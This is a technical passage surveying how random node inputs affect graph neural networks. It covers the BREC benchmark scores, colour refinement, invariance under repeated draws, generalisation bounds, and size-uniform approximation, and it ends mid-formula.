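The statistic is Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the t-test for vectors. If the true mean difference is zero and the differences are normally distributed, $T^2$ exceeds 72.34 in 5% of tests.

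Step 5 checks that the network does not classify two copies of the same graph as different. Earlier experiments often skipped this check and counted two graphs as separated if their outputs differed by more than some small number, such as 0.0001. By that rule, DropGNN, a randomised network, separates all 400 pairs in BREC. But the rule also counts all 400 pairs made of two copies of one graph as separated, even with a threshold of 0.1. DropGNN's output changes on every run, so a difference between two outputs is not evidence that the graphs differ. Under the paired test, DropGNN separates 177 pairs.

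Deterministic networks need the check too, because of rounding errors. With the threshold of 0.0001, PPGN separated 392 pairs, although it provably cannot separate more than 270. It even separated 189 pairs of identical graphs. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they added isomorphic pairs to BREC. GIN with eigenvectors of a graph matrix as inputs separated 30 of 400 such pairs. They attribute this to numerical inaccuracy in the software, though the arbitrary sign of an eigenvector could also cause it.

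In the paired test, each network trains on the same two graphs that it is tested on, so a high score doesn't show whether it can separate new graphs. If its outputs vary as the test assumes, a network that cannot separate a pair will still pass about one time in twenty, and Wang and Zhang report the best of ten repetitions. Small scores for randomised networks are therefore weak evidence that they can separate any of the pairs.

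### Randomised networks on BREC

DropGNN deletes random nodes from a graph, runs a message-passing network on what is left, and combines the results of many runs. Deleting any node of C6 leaves a path of five nodes, while deleting any node of 2C3 leaves a triangle and a separate edge. Colour refinement separates these in its second round, because each node of degree 1 has a neighbour of degree 2 in the path but of degree 1 in the separate edge.

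Wang and Zhang tested DropGNN with 100 runs per graph. They tested OSAN, which learns which edges to delete, with 20. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added RNI message passing, with and without their penalty for disagreement between draws.

| Pairs separated | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAN | 56 | 8 | 79 | 5 | 148 |
| RNI | 28 | 50 | 83 | 0 | 161 |
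| DropGNN | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
| RNI with penalty | 40 | 100 | 85 | 1 | 226 |

RNI missed more than half of the basic pairs, even though these have only ten nodes and 2-WL separates them all. The universality theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each pair, so the failures must come from training or from networks that are too small. The 100 epochs of training per pair may have been too few.

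The penalty raised the total by 65 pairs, 50 of them in the regular group. Since 2-WL separates only 50 regular pairs, at least 50 of the 100 regular pairs that the penalised network separated are ones 2-WL cannot. False positives would account for only four or five. So an ordinary message-passing network with random inputs learned to separate dozens of pairs that PPGN cannot separate with any weights. OSAN's 8 regular pairs and 5 CFI pairs are about as many as chance would give.

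DropGNN's score rose with the number of runs, from 177 pairs with 100 runs to 222 with 200, 242 with 400, 253 with 800 and 260 with 1,200. With 1,600 runs the graphics card ran out of memory. The two highest scores exceed 251, which Wang and Zhang give as DropGNN's theoretical limit, but they calculated that limit for a method that marks one node at a time. Runs that delete several nodes could explain the excess, and so could false positives. Training raised DropGNN's score with 100 runs from 8 pairs to 177, and PPGN's score from 212 to 233.

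### Deterministic networks on BREC

Ma, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners*, tested a graph transformer called PPGT. In a transformer, every node receives information from every other node, not just its neighbours, so the network needs extra input describing how the nodes are connected. For each pair of nodes, PPGT receives the probabilities that a random walk from one is at the other after various numbers of steps. Flora, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks*, gave a transformer just one number per pair, the biharmonic distance, which depends on the connections in the whole graph.

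| Pairs separated | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with biharmonic distance | 60 | 49 | 100 | 11 | 220 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| PPGT | 60 | 50 | 100 | 24 | 234 |
| 2-WL itself | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| N²GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 287 |
| PPGT with inputs from I²-GNN | 60 | 120 | 100 | 24 | 304 |

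I²-GNN runs a network on the subgraph around each node and is especially good at counting cycles. N²GNN is a higher-order network. Feeding the output of I²-GNN into PPGT gives the highest score, 304.

All of these methods separate every basic and extension pair, which no randomised method does. But they too fall short of their theoretical power in the CFI group, where PPGN separates 23 of the 60 pairs it could separate in principle. These graphs are large, and the information that distinguishes them may have to travel a long way. 2-WL itself separates only 193 pairs after one round and needs five rounds to reach its total of 270. Ma and colleagues raised PPGT's CFI score from 8 to 24 by passing its random-walk probabilities through sine and cosine functions. This adds no information about the graph but makes small differences between the probabilities easier to learn.

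Random inputs therefore let a message-passing network get past colour refinement with little extra memory, but not yet reliably. With the penalty, RNI comes within seven graph pairs of PPGN while storing one vector per node instead of one per pair of nodes. It still fails to separate 20 basic graph pairs that every deterministic method in the table separates.

### Randomness only where colour refinement is stuck

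RNI gives random values to all nodes, including those that colour refinement already tells apart. Franks, Kloft and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic approach to random data augmentation on graph neural networks*, proposed adding randomness only where it is needed. Their method, individualisation-refinement initialisation, borrows from the fastest practical programs for graph isomorphism:

1. Run colour refinement until no colour splits.
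2. If some nodes still share a colour, choose one of the shared colours by a rule that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.
3. Pick a random node of that colour and give it a colour of its own.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop once all nodes have different colours.

The network then gets $d$ extra inputs per node, for some fixed $d$. The first is 1 for the node picked first and 0 for all others, the second is 1 for the node picked second, and so on. If fewer than $d$ picks were needed, the remaining inputs mark other nodes in order of colour, without randomness.

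In C6 the first pick can be any of the six nodes. Colour refinement then groups the others by distance from it, which leaves two pairs of mirror images. Picking one node from either pair makes all six nodes distinct. There are $6 \times 2 = 12$ outcomes, but a rotation or reflection of C6 turns any of them into any other, so the network gives the same output for all twelve. With RNI, the output can change on every draw.

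Franks and colleagues proved that $n - 1$ picks are enough for universality on graphs with $n$ nodes. Four are enough for planar graphs that stay connected after the removal of any two nodes. The rule is to pick a node with at most five neighbours, which every planar graph has, and then three of its neighbours. At least two of the three are next to each other around the node, so those two lie on a common face with it. A lemma of Kiefer and colleagues shows that giving three nodes on one face their own colours lets colour refinement distinguish all the rest.

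Two older methods fit the same scheme. Relational pooling picks nodes without any refinement, and CLIP refines only once, before the first pick.

Franks and colleagues compared these methods on GIN, using the same automated search over up to 50 settings for each. The scores below are ROC-AUC for plain RNI and individualisation-refinement initialisation (IR), both from a single draw and from an average over several draws. The triangle tasks come from Sato and colleagues.

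| Test set | RNI, one draw | IR, one draw | RNI, averaged | IR, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, 20 nodes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Triangles, 100 nodes | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| EXP | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CEXP | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Skip-link graphs | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

IR does badly on triangles in the larger graphs because a node can detect that it is in a triangle only if a marked node is nearby, and IR marks only a few nodes, whereas RNI gives every node a random value. Averaging over several draws helps IR because each draw marks different nodes.

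Franks and colleagues could not explain why RNI does worse on the skip-link graphs. One possible reason is that all nodes in each graph are alike, so marking any one of them gives the same marked graph, and IR leaves little randomness for the network to learn to ignore.

Neither method was consistently better across three real datasets of molecules and proteins. Franks and colleagues also report that their automated search removed the training difficulties that Abboud and colleagues had found with RNI. The search adds computation because it trains a network for every setting it tries.

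### How often colour refinement fails on real data

All these test sets include graphs chosen because colour refinement fails on them. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, counted how often it fails on eleven standard datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. A graph counts as identified if no non-isomorphic graph in the dataset has the same colours. One round of colour refinement identified every graph in eight of the datasets and more than 94% in two others. Three rounds identified every graph in these ten datasets. In the eleventh, MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, colour refinement identified 32% of the graphs after one round, 93% after two and 96% after three.

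Zopf also calculated the highest accuracy that a message-passing network could reach, by giving each group of graphs with the same colours its most common label.

| Dataset | Graphs | Ceiling with node labels | Ceiling without node labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 100% | 96.8% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | has no labels | 98.0% |
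| IMDB-B | 1,000 | has no labels | 88.6% |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | has no labels | 63.3% |

The low ceilings for the two IMDB datasets come from isomorphic graphs with different labels, not from the limits of colour refinement. Only 42% of the graphs in IMDB-B and 19% of those in IMDB-M are unique. The rest have isomorphic copies in the same dataset, which even a more powerful network could not tell apart.

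Training often limited accuracy more than expressiveness did. When Zopf trained one-layer GINs simply to fit the data, they reached 99.3% on NCI1 but only 76.2% on COLLAB, far below the ceiling set by their expressiveness. Zopf concludes that limited expressiveness does not matter in practice, and that if more expressive networks do better on such data, the reason is probably not their expressiveness.

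The ceilings support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They are calculated on the same graphs that supply the labels, so they measure how well a network could memorise the dataset. On NCI1, counting the atoms of each type in a molecule and ignoring the bonds gives a ceiling of 91.3%, but GIN, which also uses the bonds, scored 82.7% on new graphs.

### Counting rings in molecules

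Flora and colleagues accept that colour refinement separates most graphs in real benchmarks, but argue that expressiveness still matters because it determines which graph properties a network can compute. Suppose the task is to count five-membered rings, and the dataset contains decalin but not bicyclopentyl. Colour refinement may well tell apart every molecule in the dataset, in which case the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. But a message-passing network that correctly answers 0 for decalin will also answer 0 for bicyclopentyl, which has two such rings. The network can fit the labels only through other features that happen to correlate with these rings in the training data.

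A small change to the computation recovers some of these counts. Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives*, take a network whose three layers each add up the neighbours' values, and differentiate a node's final value with respect to its own initial value. The derivative is the number of three-step walks from the node back to itself, which shows whether the node lies on a triangle, as PPGN's matrix products do. Random inputs can estimate the same numbers, as with the five-cycles in EXP, but the derivative gives them exactly and without any random draws.

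Rings matter directly in ZINC, a popular real-data benchmark of 12,000 molecules, because the solubility score to be predicted includes a penalty for large rings. Ma and colleagues list the errors below. The first three networks use ordinary message passing, and GRIT is another graph transformer.

| Network | BREC pairs separated | Average error on ZINC |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0 | 0.526 |
| GCN | 0 | 0.367 |
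| PNA | 0 | 0.188 |
| I²-GNN | 281 | 0.083 |
| GRIT | 218 | 0.059 |
| N²GNN | 287 | 0.059 |
| PPGT | 234 | 0.057 |

Every network in the table that goes beyond colour refinement has less than half the error of the best one that does not. This is the strongest evidence here that the limit matters for real molecules, but it is indirect, because the networks also differ in many other ways. PNA, which aggregates neighbours in several ways at once, has about a third of GIN's error although it has no more separating power. Among the more powerful networks, a higher BREC score is not associated with a lower error. For example, I²-GNN separates 47 more pairs than PPGT but has a larger error.

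Flora and colleagues changed only the inputs of one transformer, which makes for a cleaner comparison. With eight numbers for each pair of nodes, the error on ZINC was 0.082 when the numbers counted walks of different lengths and 0.076 when they were biharmonic-type distances. Using four of each lowered the error to 0.064. The choice of structural information clearly matters on this task, even when the amount of input stays the same.

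The extra power makes almost no difference on other molecular data. Ma and colleagues also report results on two tasks with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. In predicting structural properties, a plain GCN had an average error of 0.2460 and PPGT had 0.2450, a gap smaller than the variation between PPGT's runs. In predicting biological function, the GCN had an average precision of 0.686 and PPGT had 0.696.

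## Whether trained networks learn structure or memorise random values

Random values make nodes distinguishable, but they also give a network something irrelevant to fit. Suppose a training set contains C6 with the label 1, and one of its nodes receives the value 0.31. A network could learn that C6 has the label 1, or that any graph with a node of value 0.31 does. Both rules fit this example, but the second is useless on new graphs and fails on C6 once the values change.

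Both the risk that a network memorises random values and the way it fails depend on whether those values stay fixed during training. If each graph keeps the same values throughout, the network can use them to identify the graph. If training draws new values on each pass, as in random node initialisation (RNI), a rule tied to particular values stops working on the next pass.

### Values that stay fixed

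Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of memorising in *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks*. Their datasets included IMDB-B, in which many isomorphic graphs have different labels. By Zopf's count, no invariant function can label more than 88.6% of its graphs correctly. A five-layer network fitted about 75% of the training graphs without random values and 100% with them, so it must have used the values to tell isomorphic graphs apart. This is possible only if each training graph keeps the same values throughout training.

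On new graphs, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 62.4%, though the second figure varied by 9 points between runs. The drop was clearer on the chemical dataset NCI1. Both networks fitted nearly all of the training molecules there, but the network with random values scored 67.1% on new molecules, compared with 83.8% for the one without them.

### Counting the versions of a graph

Pellizzoni and colleagues explain the need for more data through the VC dimension. For a class of networks, this is the largest number $d$ such that the class can produce all $2^d$ yes/no labellings of some set of $d$ inputs, using suitable weights for each labelling. A class with a large VC dimension can fit even arbitrary labels, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data. With high probability, the training and test error differ by at most roughly $\sqrt{2d/m}$, where $m$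 is the number of training examples.

They apply this to networks that match colour refinement. Once every node has its own identifier, such a network can separate any two graphs that differ in their edges or in the placement of the identifiers, and can give each an arbitrary answer. The VC dimension therefore equals the number of different versions that an identifier scheme can produce from the graphs in question. If these graphs are just C6 and 2C3, the counts are:

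| Identifiers | Versions of C6 | Versions of 2C3 | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers 1 to 6 in random order | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Six different random values out of 100 | 72 billion | 12 billion | 83 billion |
| Tinhofer's ordering | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Tinhofer's ordering picks nodes and refines colours in the same way as individualisation-refinement initialisation, then numbers the nodes by colour. The twelve outcomes on C6 differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they count as one version. For graphs that colour refinement identifies completely, the ordering always gives a single version, so identifiers don't raise the VC dimension.

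Bringing $\sqrt{2d/m}$ down to 0.1 takes $m = 200d$ examples, which is 400 for Tinhofer's ordering, 14,000 for random orderings and about 17 trillion for random values. Random values can need far fewer in practice, since the GCN with RNI learned EXP from 972 graphs. The theorem assumes networks that may need exponentially many weights, and Pellizzoni and colleagues leave the theory of resampled values open. They note that training on every version of every graph would reduce the VC dimension to that of an invariant model, but there are usually far too many versions to do this. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, add that bounds of this kind are loose because they do not account for the training process.

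Experiments support the ranking of the schemes, which is more believable than the numbers. On circular skip-link graphs with 17, 41 and 83 nodes, Tinhofer's ordering gave perfect test accuracy after training on a single copy of each graph. Random values and random orderings needed several renumbered copies, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew with graph size.

Tinhofer's ordering helps less on graphs that colour refinement does not identify. In another experiment, networks had to detect cycles of length five in 3-regular graphs. They fitted all the training graphs with either type of ordering, but accuracy on new graphs was no better than chance, at 50.4% with random orderings and 47.0% with Tinhofer's. Pellizzoni and colleagues then extracted each node's neighbourhood up to distance two, which is wide enough to contain a five-cycle, and numbered the nodes only within it.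 A small neighbourhood has fewer numbered versions than a whole graph. Test accuracy rose to 90.6% with random orderings and 99.6% with Tinhofer's.

Extra separating power can help a network generalise, although the VC dimension alone would suggest that it always makes generalisation harder. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) shows that if all the graphs' vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$ and the two classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart, the relevant VC dimension is of order $r^2/\lambda^2$, however many entries the vectors have. Extra power is therefore useful if it moves the classes further apart relative to the overall spread. The paper also shows that separating the graphs is not enough by itself, by constructing data in which colour refinement separates all graphs with different labels but no classifier beats chance outside the training set.

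### Measuring invariance across draws

With RNI, the network computes every training loss on values it has not met before, so memorising earlier ones gains nothing. But its answer may still depend on the draw. In their 2025 paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measure this by the invariance ratio, the share of draws that lead to the most common answer for a graph $G$:

$$\max_i \Pr\big[f(G, r) = i\big],$$

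where $r$ is the draw and $i$ runs over the possible answers. They average this over a dataset. The ratio is 1 if all draws lead to the same answer, and with two classes it cannot fall below 0.5. If it is 0.9 for a graph in a two-class task, two draws disagree 18% of the time.

Accuracy also cannot exceed the ratio, because the correct answer cannot be more frequent than the most common one. The GCN with RNI was right on about 98% of single draws on EXP, so its average ratio must have been at least about 0.98. This shows that resampling alone can train a network to be invariant to the random values.

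On real data, training usually didn't make the networks invariant to the random values. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained three kinds of message-passing network on a citation network and three sets of molecules, with 64 random coordinates per node. After every epoch they redrew the values 10,000 times for each of up to 1,000 examples. Most ratios started high and fell during training. A network that ignores the random values has a ratio of 1, so the fall suggests that the networks gradually began to use them, but not in an invariant way. The pattern was the same with eight random coordinates.

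They also list final ratios for more networks and datasets. These are the ones for TransformerConv, a message-passing network with attention:

| Dataset | Task | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | subject area of a paper | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ogbg-molhiv | does a molecule inhibit HIV? | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| ogbg-molbace | does it bind to an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease? | 0.70 | 0.68 |
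| ogbg-molbbbp | does it pass the blood-brain barrier? | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ogbl-collab | will two authors collaborate? | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Squirrel | class of a web page | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe this as overfitting, but it differs from the memorising seen on IMDB-B. The ratios are almost as low on the training sets as on the test sets, so these networks also gave unstable answers on their training graphs. On the blood-brain barrier task, the ratio of 0.50 means that each fresh draw was equally likely to produce either answer. The network's accuracy on its own training molecules was therefore at most 50%, and always giving the more common answer would have done at least as well.

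A high ratio doesn't show that a network has learned anything from the random values either. In a second experiment, networks had to find the nodes that lie on a triangle in 100-node graphs with varied degrees. With RNI, GraphConv, the simple layer of Morris and colleagues, had a ratio of 0.93 on the test set, but its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 75.4% when every node started with the same constant. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues (2024) conclude that the network failed to use the random values.

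The training set may have been too small. It had 500 nodes, whereas Sato and colleagues trained on 1,000 graphs of 20 nodes each and found that networks with random features did learn to detect triangles. The graphs also differed, so the comparison does not show whether the size of the training set was the cause.

### A penalty for disagreement

Both papers by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. The 2024 version is called SIRI and the 2025 version ICON, but the penalty is the same. Each training step runs the network on two draws for the same graph, which gives final node vectors $H_1$ and $H_2$, and minimises

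$$\text{task loss} + \frac{1}{n d}\,\lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $d$ the length of each vector. Only the first draw counts towards the task loss.

The penalty applies only to the last layer because, if every layer's output were the same for all identifiers, the network could provably compute only what a network without identifiers can. When only the last layer is invariant, a three-layer network can still check whether a node's own identifier has returned around a triangle, because the vectors in its first two layers may change with the identifiers.

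On the triangle task, the penalty brought the ratio to 1.00 on the test set for GraphConv and GAT (a network with attention) and to 0.99 for GIN. Unlike RNI alone, it also improved accuracy. The training graphs grew by adding one node at a time with two edges, and the denser test graphs in the table grew with three edges per new node:

| Accuracy (%) | Constant input | RNI | RNI with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
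| GraphConv, similar graphs | 75.4 | 74.9 | 88.5 |
| GIN, similar graphs | 76.1 | 72.2 | 91.0 |
| GAT, similar graphs | 75.0 | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| GraphConv, denser graphs | 53.7 | 57.0 | 78.2 |
| GIN, denser graphs | 56.3 | 55.0 | 71.2 |
| GAT, denser graphs | 56.1 | 58.9 | 79.3 |

The penalty would be just as small if a network did not use the random values, so the gain must come from the two terms together. The same penalty raised RNI's score on BREC and shortened training on EXP. An optional extra step tries several second draws and trains on the one whose result differs most from the first draw's. This step raised GraphConv's accuracy on similar graphs from 88.5% to 90.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

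A network can be invariant to the node identifiers on its training graphs without being invariant to them on other graphs. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove this with a function that computes a graph property on the training graphs and returns the sum of the identifiers on all others. A network large enough to recognise each training graph could represent this function. On the triangle task, no gap in invariance appeared between the training graphs and other graphs.

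### Averaging and voting

Another remedy leaves training unchanged and takes a majority vote over several runs of the trained network, each with a new draw of random values. Voting over five draws cuts an error rate of 10% to 0.9%, but it helps only if most single draws are right. If a single draw gives the right answer for a graph with probability 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.32 over five draws and about 0.02 over 101. With enough draws, each graph gets its most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

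The effect on a whole dataset therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Here are three imaginary networks for a two-class task, all with 70% accuracy on single draws:

| How the errors are distributed | Invariance ratio | Vote over 5 draws | Vote over very many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every graph is right on 70% of draws | 0.70 | 84% | 100% |
| 70% of graphs are always right, the others never | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
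| 60% of graphs are always right, the others on a quarter of draws | 0.90 | 64% | 60% |

The first network has learned the right answer for every graph but does not give it on every draw, whereas the second has learned wrong answers for some graphs, which more draws cannot correct. GraphConv with the penalty resembles the second network on the triangle task, because it misclassified more than a tenth of the nodes in similar graphs even though its answers hardly ever changed from draw to draw.

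Because the logarithmic loss is convex, averaging the predicted probabilities never gives a higher loss than the individual predictions have on average. This holds even on a graph where voting would make the answer worse. In the 2022 tests by Franks, Kloft and colleagues, averaging raised the score of RNI on every artificial test set.

### Invariance by design

PEARL averages over random draws inside the network, both during and after training. Kanatsoulis and colleagues call the averaged node vectors positional encodings because each one describes its node's place in the graph. These encodings are almost equivariant, so the second network, which makes the prediction, has little randomness to fit.

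A small calculation shows why averaging doesn't also remove the useful information. Give each node an independent random value with mean 0 and variance 1, and write them as a vector $r$. Let two layers of message passing compute $s = Ar + A^2 r$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix. The mean of $s_v$ is 0 for every node and therefore useless, but the mean of its square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_v^2\big] = (A^2)_{vv} + 2(A^3)_{vv} + (A^4)_{vv}.$$

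The middle term counts walks around triangles. The total is $2 + 0 + 6 = 8$ for each node of C6 and $2 + 4 + 6 = 12$ for each node of 2C3. If the random values are normally distributed, the average over 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 1.1 in the first graph and 1.7 in the second, which is small enough to show the difference at most nodes. The network must apply a non-linear function, here the square, before averaging. Kanatsoulis and colleagues report that 10 to 100 draws are usually enough in practice.

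On graph classification, PEARL was up to 6% better than encodings based on small subgraphs and eigenvector encodings that take little compute. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) uses the same averaged encodings to give language models information about graphs.

Marking every node in turn avoids randomness. PEARL has a variant for small graphs that runs the network once per node, starting that node with 1 and all others with 0. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, build a family of networks on this idea. At depth 1, the network runs once for each node $v$ with $v$ marked and keeps the resulting vector of $v$. At depth 2, it marks a second node within each of these runs, and so on.

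These networks are strictly invariant, and at depth $n$ they separate all non-isomorphic graphs with $n$ nodes. They need little memory if the runs are done one at a time, but depth $d$ takes about $n^d$ runs, which is a million for a graph of 1,000 nodes at depth 2. To reduce the computation, Soeteman and ten Cate restrict each run to the neighbourhood of the marked node. Networks with depths up to 2 improved results on ZINC and separated strongly regular graphs.

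A network can also keep the noise but respect its symmetries. For example, if each node has several independent random coordinates with the same distribution, swapping the first and second at every node gives an equally likely draw. A network with this symmetry built in does not have to learn from examples that the swap is irrelevant. In *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*, Wang (not the Wang who built BREC) and Zhang (2025) argue that networks need more data when the noise is unstructured. Their network, ENGNN, uses the symmetries of noise to need less data. It improved predictions about nodes, links, subgraphs and whole graphs, and did about as well as models designed for each task.

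### Accuracy on real data

In the early experiments by Sato and colleagues and by Murphy and colleagues, random inputs made little difference on real data. Later experiments found clear harm. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared five networks on six datasets, with and without RNI and with the penalty. The results for GraphConv with 64 random coordinates were:

| Dataset | Measure | No random values | RNI | RNI with penalty |
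|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | accuracy | 72.1 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| ogbg-molhiv | ROC-AUC × 100 | 70.3 | 56.4 | 68.6 |
| ogbg-molbace | ROC-AUC × 100 | 62.6 | 52.3 | 65.7 |
| ogbg-molbbbp | ROC-AUC × 100 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| ogbl-collab | true links ranked above all but the top false ones (%) | 46.2 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Squirrel | accuracy | 32.4 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

When they repeated the comparison with eight random coordinates, RNI lowered the score in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, by a median of about four points and at most 18. Adding the penalty to RNI always raised the score. With 64 coordinates, RNI with the penalty also beat the network without random values in 23 of the 30 combinations. Many of these gains are only a point or two, about the size of the variation between the three training runs behind each figure.

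It has not been established why these results disagree with the earlier experiments. Sato and colleagues added only one random value per node, but the number of values may not explain the difference, since eight did about as much harm as 64. Murphy and colleagues averaged over random draws and started from a stronger network. Colour refinement already separates most graphs in such datasets, so random values can add little and can still make training harder.

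Pellizzoni and colleagues found that adding fewer arbitrary differences does less harm. They modified Tinhofer's ordering to number only nodes that still share a colour after a few rounds of refinement. In a full ordering, replacing one atom in a molecule can shift the numbers of many others, so similar molecules may end up looking very different. The modified version leaves most nodes as they are. Test accuracy with five-layer networks was:

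| Identifiers | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | IMDB-B | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 83.0% | 71.8% | 56.1% |
| Fixed random values | 67.1% | 73.1% | 62.4% | 56.8% |
| Random ordering | 67.8% | 70.9% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Tinhofer's ordering | 71.5% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| Tinhofer's, shared colours only | 81.9% | 82.6% | 67.8% | 79.5% |

COLLAB, used here with two classes, is the one dataset where identifiers helped. Part of the gain came from fixing poor training, since the five-layer network without identifiers classified only 57% of its training graphs correctly. A two-layer network without identifiers reached 75.3% accuracy on new graphs. Adding random values lowered this to 72.1%, while the modified Tinhofer ordering raised it to 80.8%.

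## Whether one trained network works on graphs of every size

The universality theorem of Abboud and colleagues provides a separate network for each maximum number of nodes. A trained network has fixed weights, and people often want to use it on graphs larger than any in its training set, for example because large instances are impractical to label. The theorem doesn't cover this use. *Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2025) argues that a separate guarantee for each size has little practical value, because such a network may amount to a lookup table that fails on anything larger.

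Larger graphs need finer precision to give every node its own code. Among $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the two closest are typically about $1/n^2$ apart, so the function that maps them to different codes must get steeper as $n$ grows. For $\delta = 0.1$, the slope in the universality proof rises from 400,000 at ten nodes to 400 billion at a thousand. A network with fixed weights has a fixed slope, so on large enough graphs some nodes will get nearly the same code.

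The networks for larger graphs don't always have to be enormous. Grohe proved in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that families of networks with polynomial size, bounded depth and random inputs can compute exactly the properties that bounded-depth threshold circuits can. This settles much of the question he had left open in 2021, but each family still contains a separate network for each graph size.

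### Size-uniform approximation

Nerem and colleagues study what a single network can do. Let $\bar F(G)$ be the mean output of a network $F$ on the graph $G$ over all draws. A class of networks size-uniformly approximates an invariant function $T$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it contains one network $F$ with

$$|\bar F(G) - T(G)| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every graph } G \text{ of every size.}$$

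Distance is one obstacle to separating the cycle of sixty nodes from the two cycles of thirty. The structure within eight steps of any node is the same in both graphs, so an eight-layer network that averages its node vectors and applies a linear function to the result has the same mean output on each. With more layers, the same problem occurs on longer cycles.

The main theorem of Nerem and colleagues also covers graphs in which every two nodes are at most two steps apart, so it isn't about distance. It needs a condition on how strongly the output reacts to the random values. A network is uniformly $L$-Lipschitz if, for every graph and any two assignments $x$ and $x'$ of input values,

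$$|F(G, x) - F(G, x')| \leq L \max_v \lVert x_v - x'_v \rVert,$$

with the same $L$ for all sizes. If no node's value changes by more than 0.001, the output changes by at most $0.001L$, whether the graph has ten nodes or ten million.

Networks with fixed weights, ReLU activations and a readout that averages over all nodes meet this condition if they aggregate neighbours by mean, maximum, minimum, or a sum divided by the number of nodes in the graph. A plain sum over neighbours, as in GIN, meets it only if node degrees are bounded, because small changes at many neighbours add up to a large one. A readout that sums over all nodes fails for the same reason, even if degrees are bounded, so the theorem does not cover the usual GIN.

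### A finite palette

Under this condition, a network cannot use arbitrarily fine differences between random values. Suppose the values are uniform between 0 and 1, and we round each to the nearest of $q$ evenly spaced values, which Nerem and colleagues call colours. Each value moves by at most $1/(2q)$, so the mean output changes by at most $L/(2q)$. With $L = 10$ and 100 colours, the change is at most 0.05 on every graph. In a graph with a million nodes, about 10,000 nodes then share each colour, so a colour does not identify a single node. The EXP networks that kept their accuracy with rounded inputs are consistent with this.

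Shared colours can still be useful at every size. Give each node a random value $r_v$ of 1 or −1, let $M$ replace each node's value by the average of its neighbours' values, and compute

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \big|\,r_v + (M^3 r)_v\,\big|.$$

Since $|a + b| = 1 + ab$ when $a$ is 1 or −1 and $b$ lies between −1 and 1, the mean of $F$ is 1 plus the average probability that a three-step random walk ends at its start. This probability is 0 in C6 and 1/4 in 2C3. The mean of $F$ is therefore 1 for any number of separate copies of C6 and 1.25 for the same number of copies of 2C3, so one three-layer network with two colours separates these graphs at every size.

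### Graphs that need exponentially many draws

In that example, each copy contributes a little evidence, and averaging combines it. Nerem and colleagues get their negative result from graphs where one missing piece of evidence makes all the rest useless.

The construction starts with $k$ pairs of nodes. In each pair, one node is adjacent to all six nodes of a copy of 2C3, and the other is adjacent to all six nodes of a copy of C6. A binary tree of Cai-Fürer-Immerman gadgets connects the pairs and ends in a single root pair. The two graphs differ only in which root node has an extra leaf. To tell them apart, colour refinement must determine, for each of the $k$ pairs, which node is adjacent to the triangles.

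Random colours sometimes hide this. If all six nodes of the 2C3 block get one colour, and all six of the C6 block get one colour (not necessarily the same), refinement can't distinguish the two blocks. Each block has a single colour with probability $q^{-5}$, so this happens to a given pair with probability $q^{-10}$. The gadgets then have a symmetry that swaps the two nodes of that pair, and those of every pair on the way to the root, and so moves the leaf to the other root node. Refinement is equally likely to give any particular result for either graph, so the draw does not help distinguish them.

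A draw helps only if no pair is hidden, which has probability $(1 - q^{-10})^k$. The graphs have $n = 20k - 5$ nodes, and any test that is right at least two thirds of the time needs at least

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - q^{-10})^{-k} = \exp\big(\Omega(n/q^{10})\big)$$

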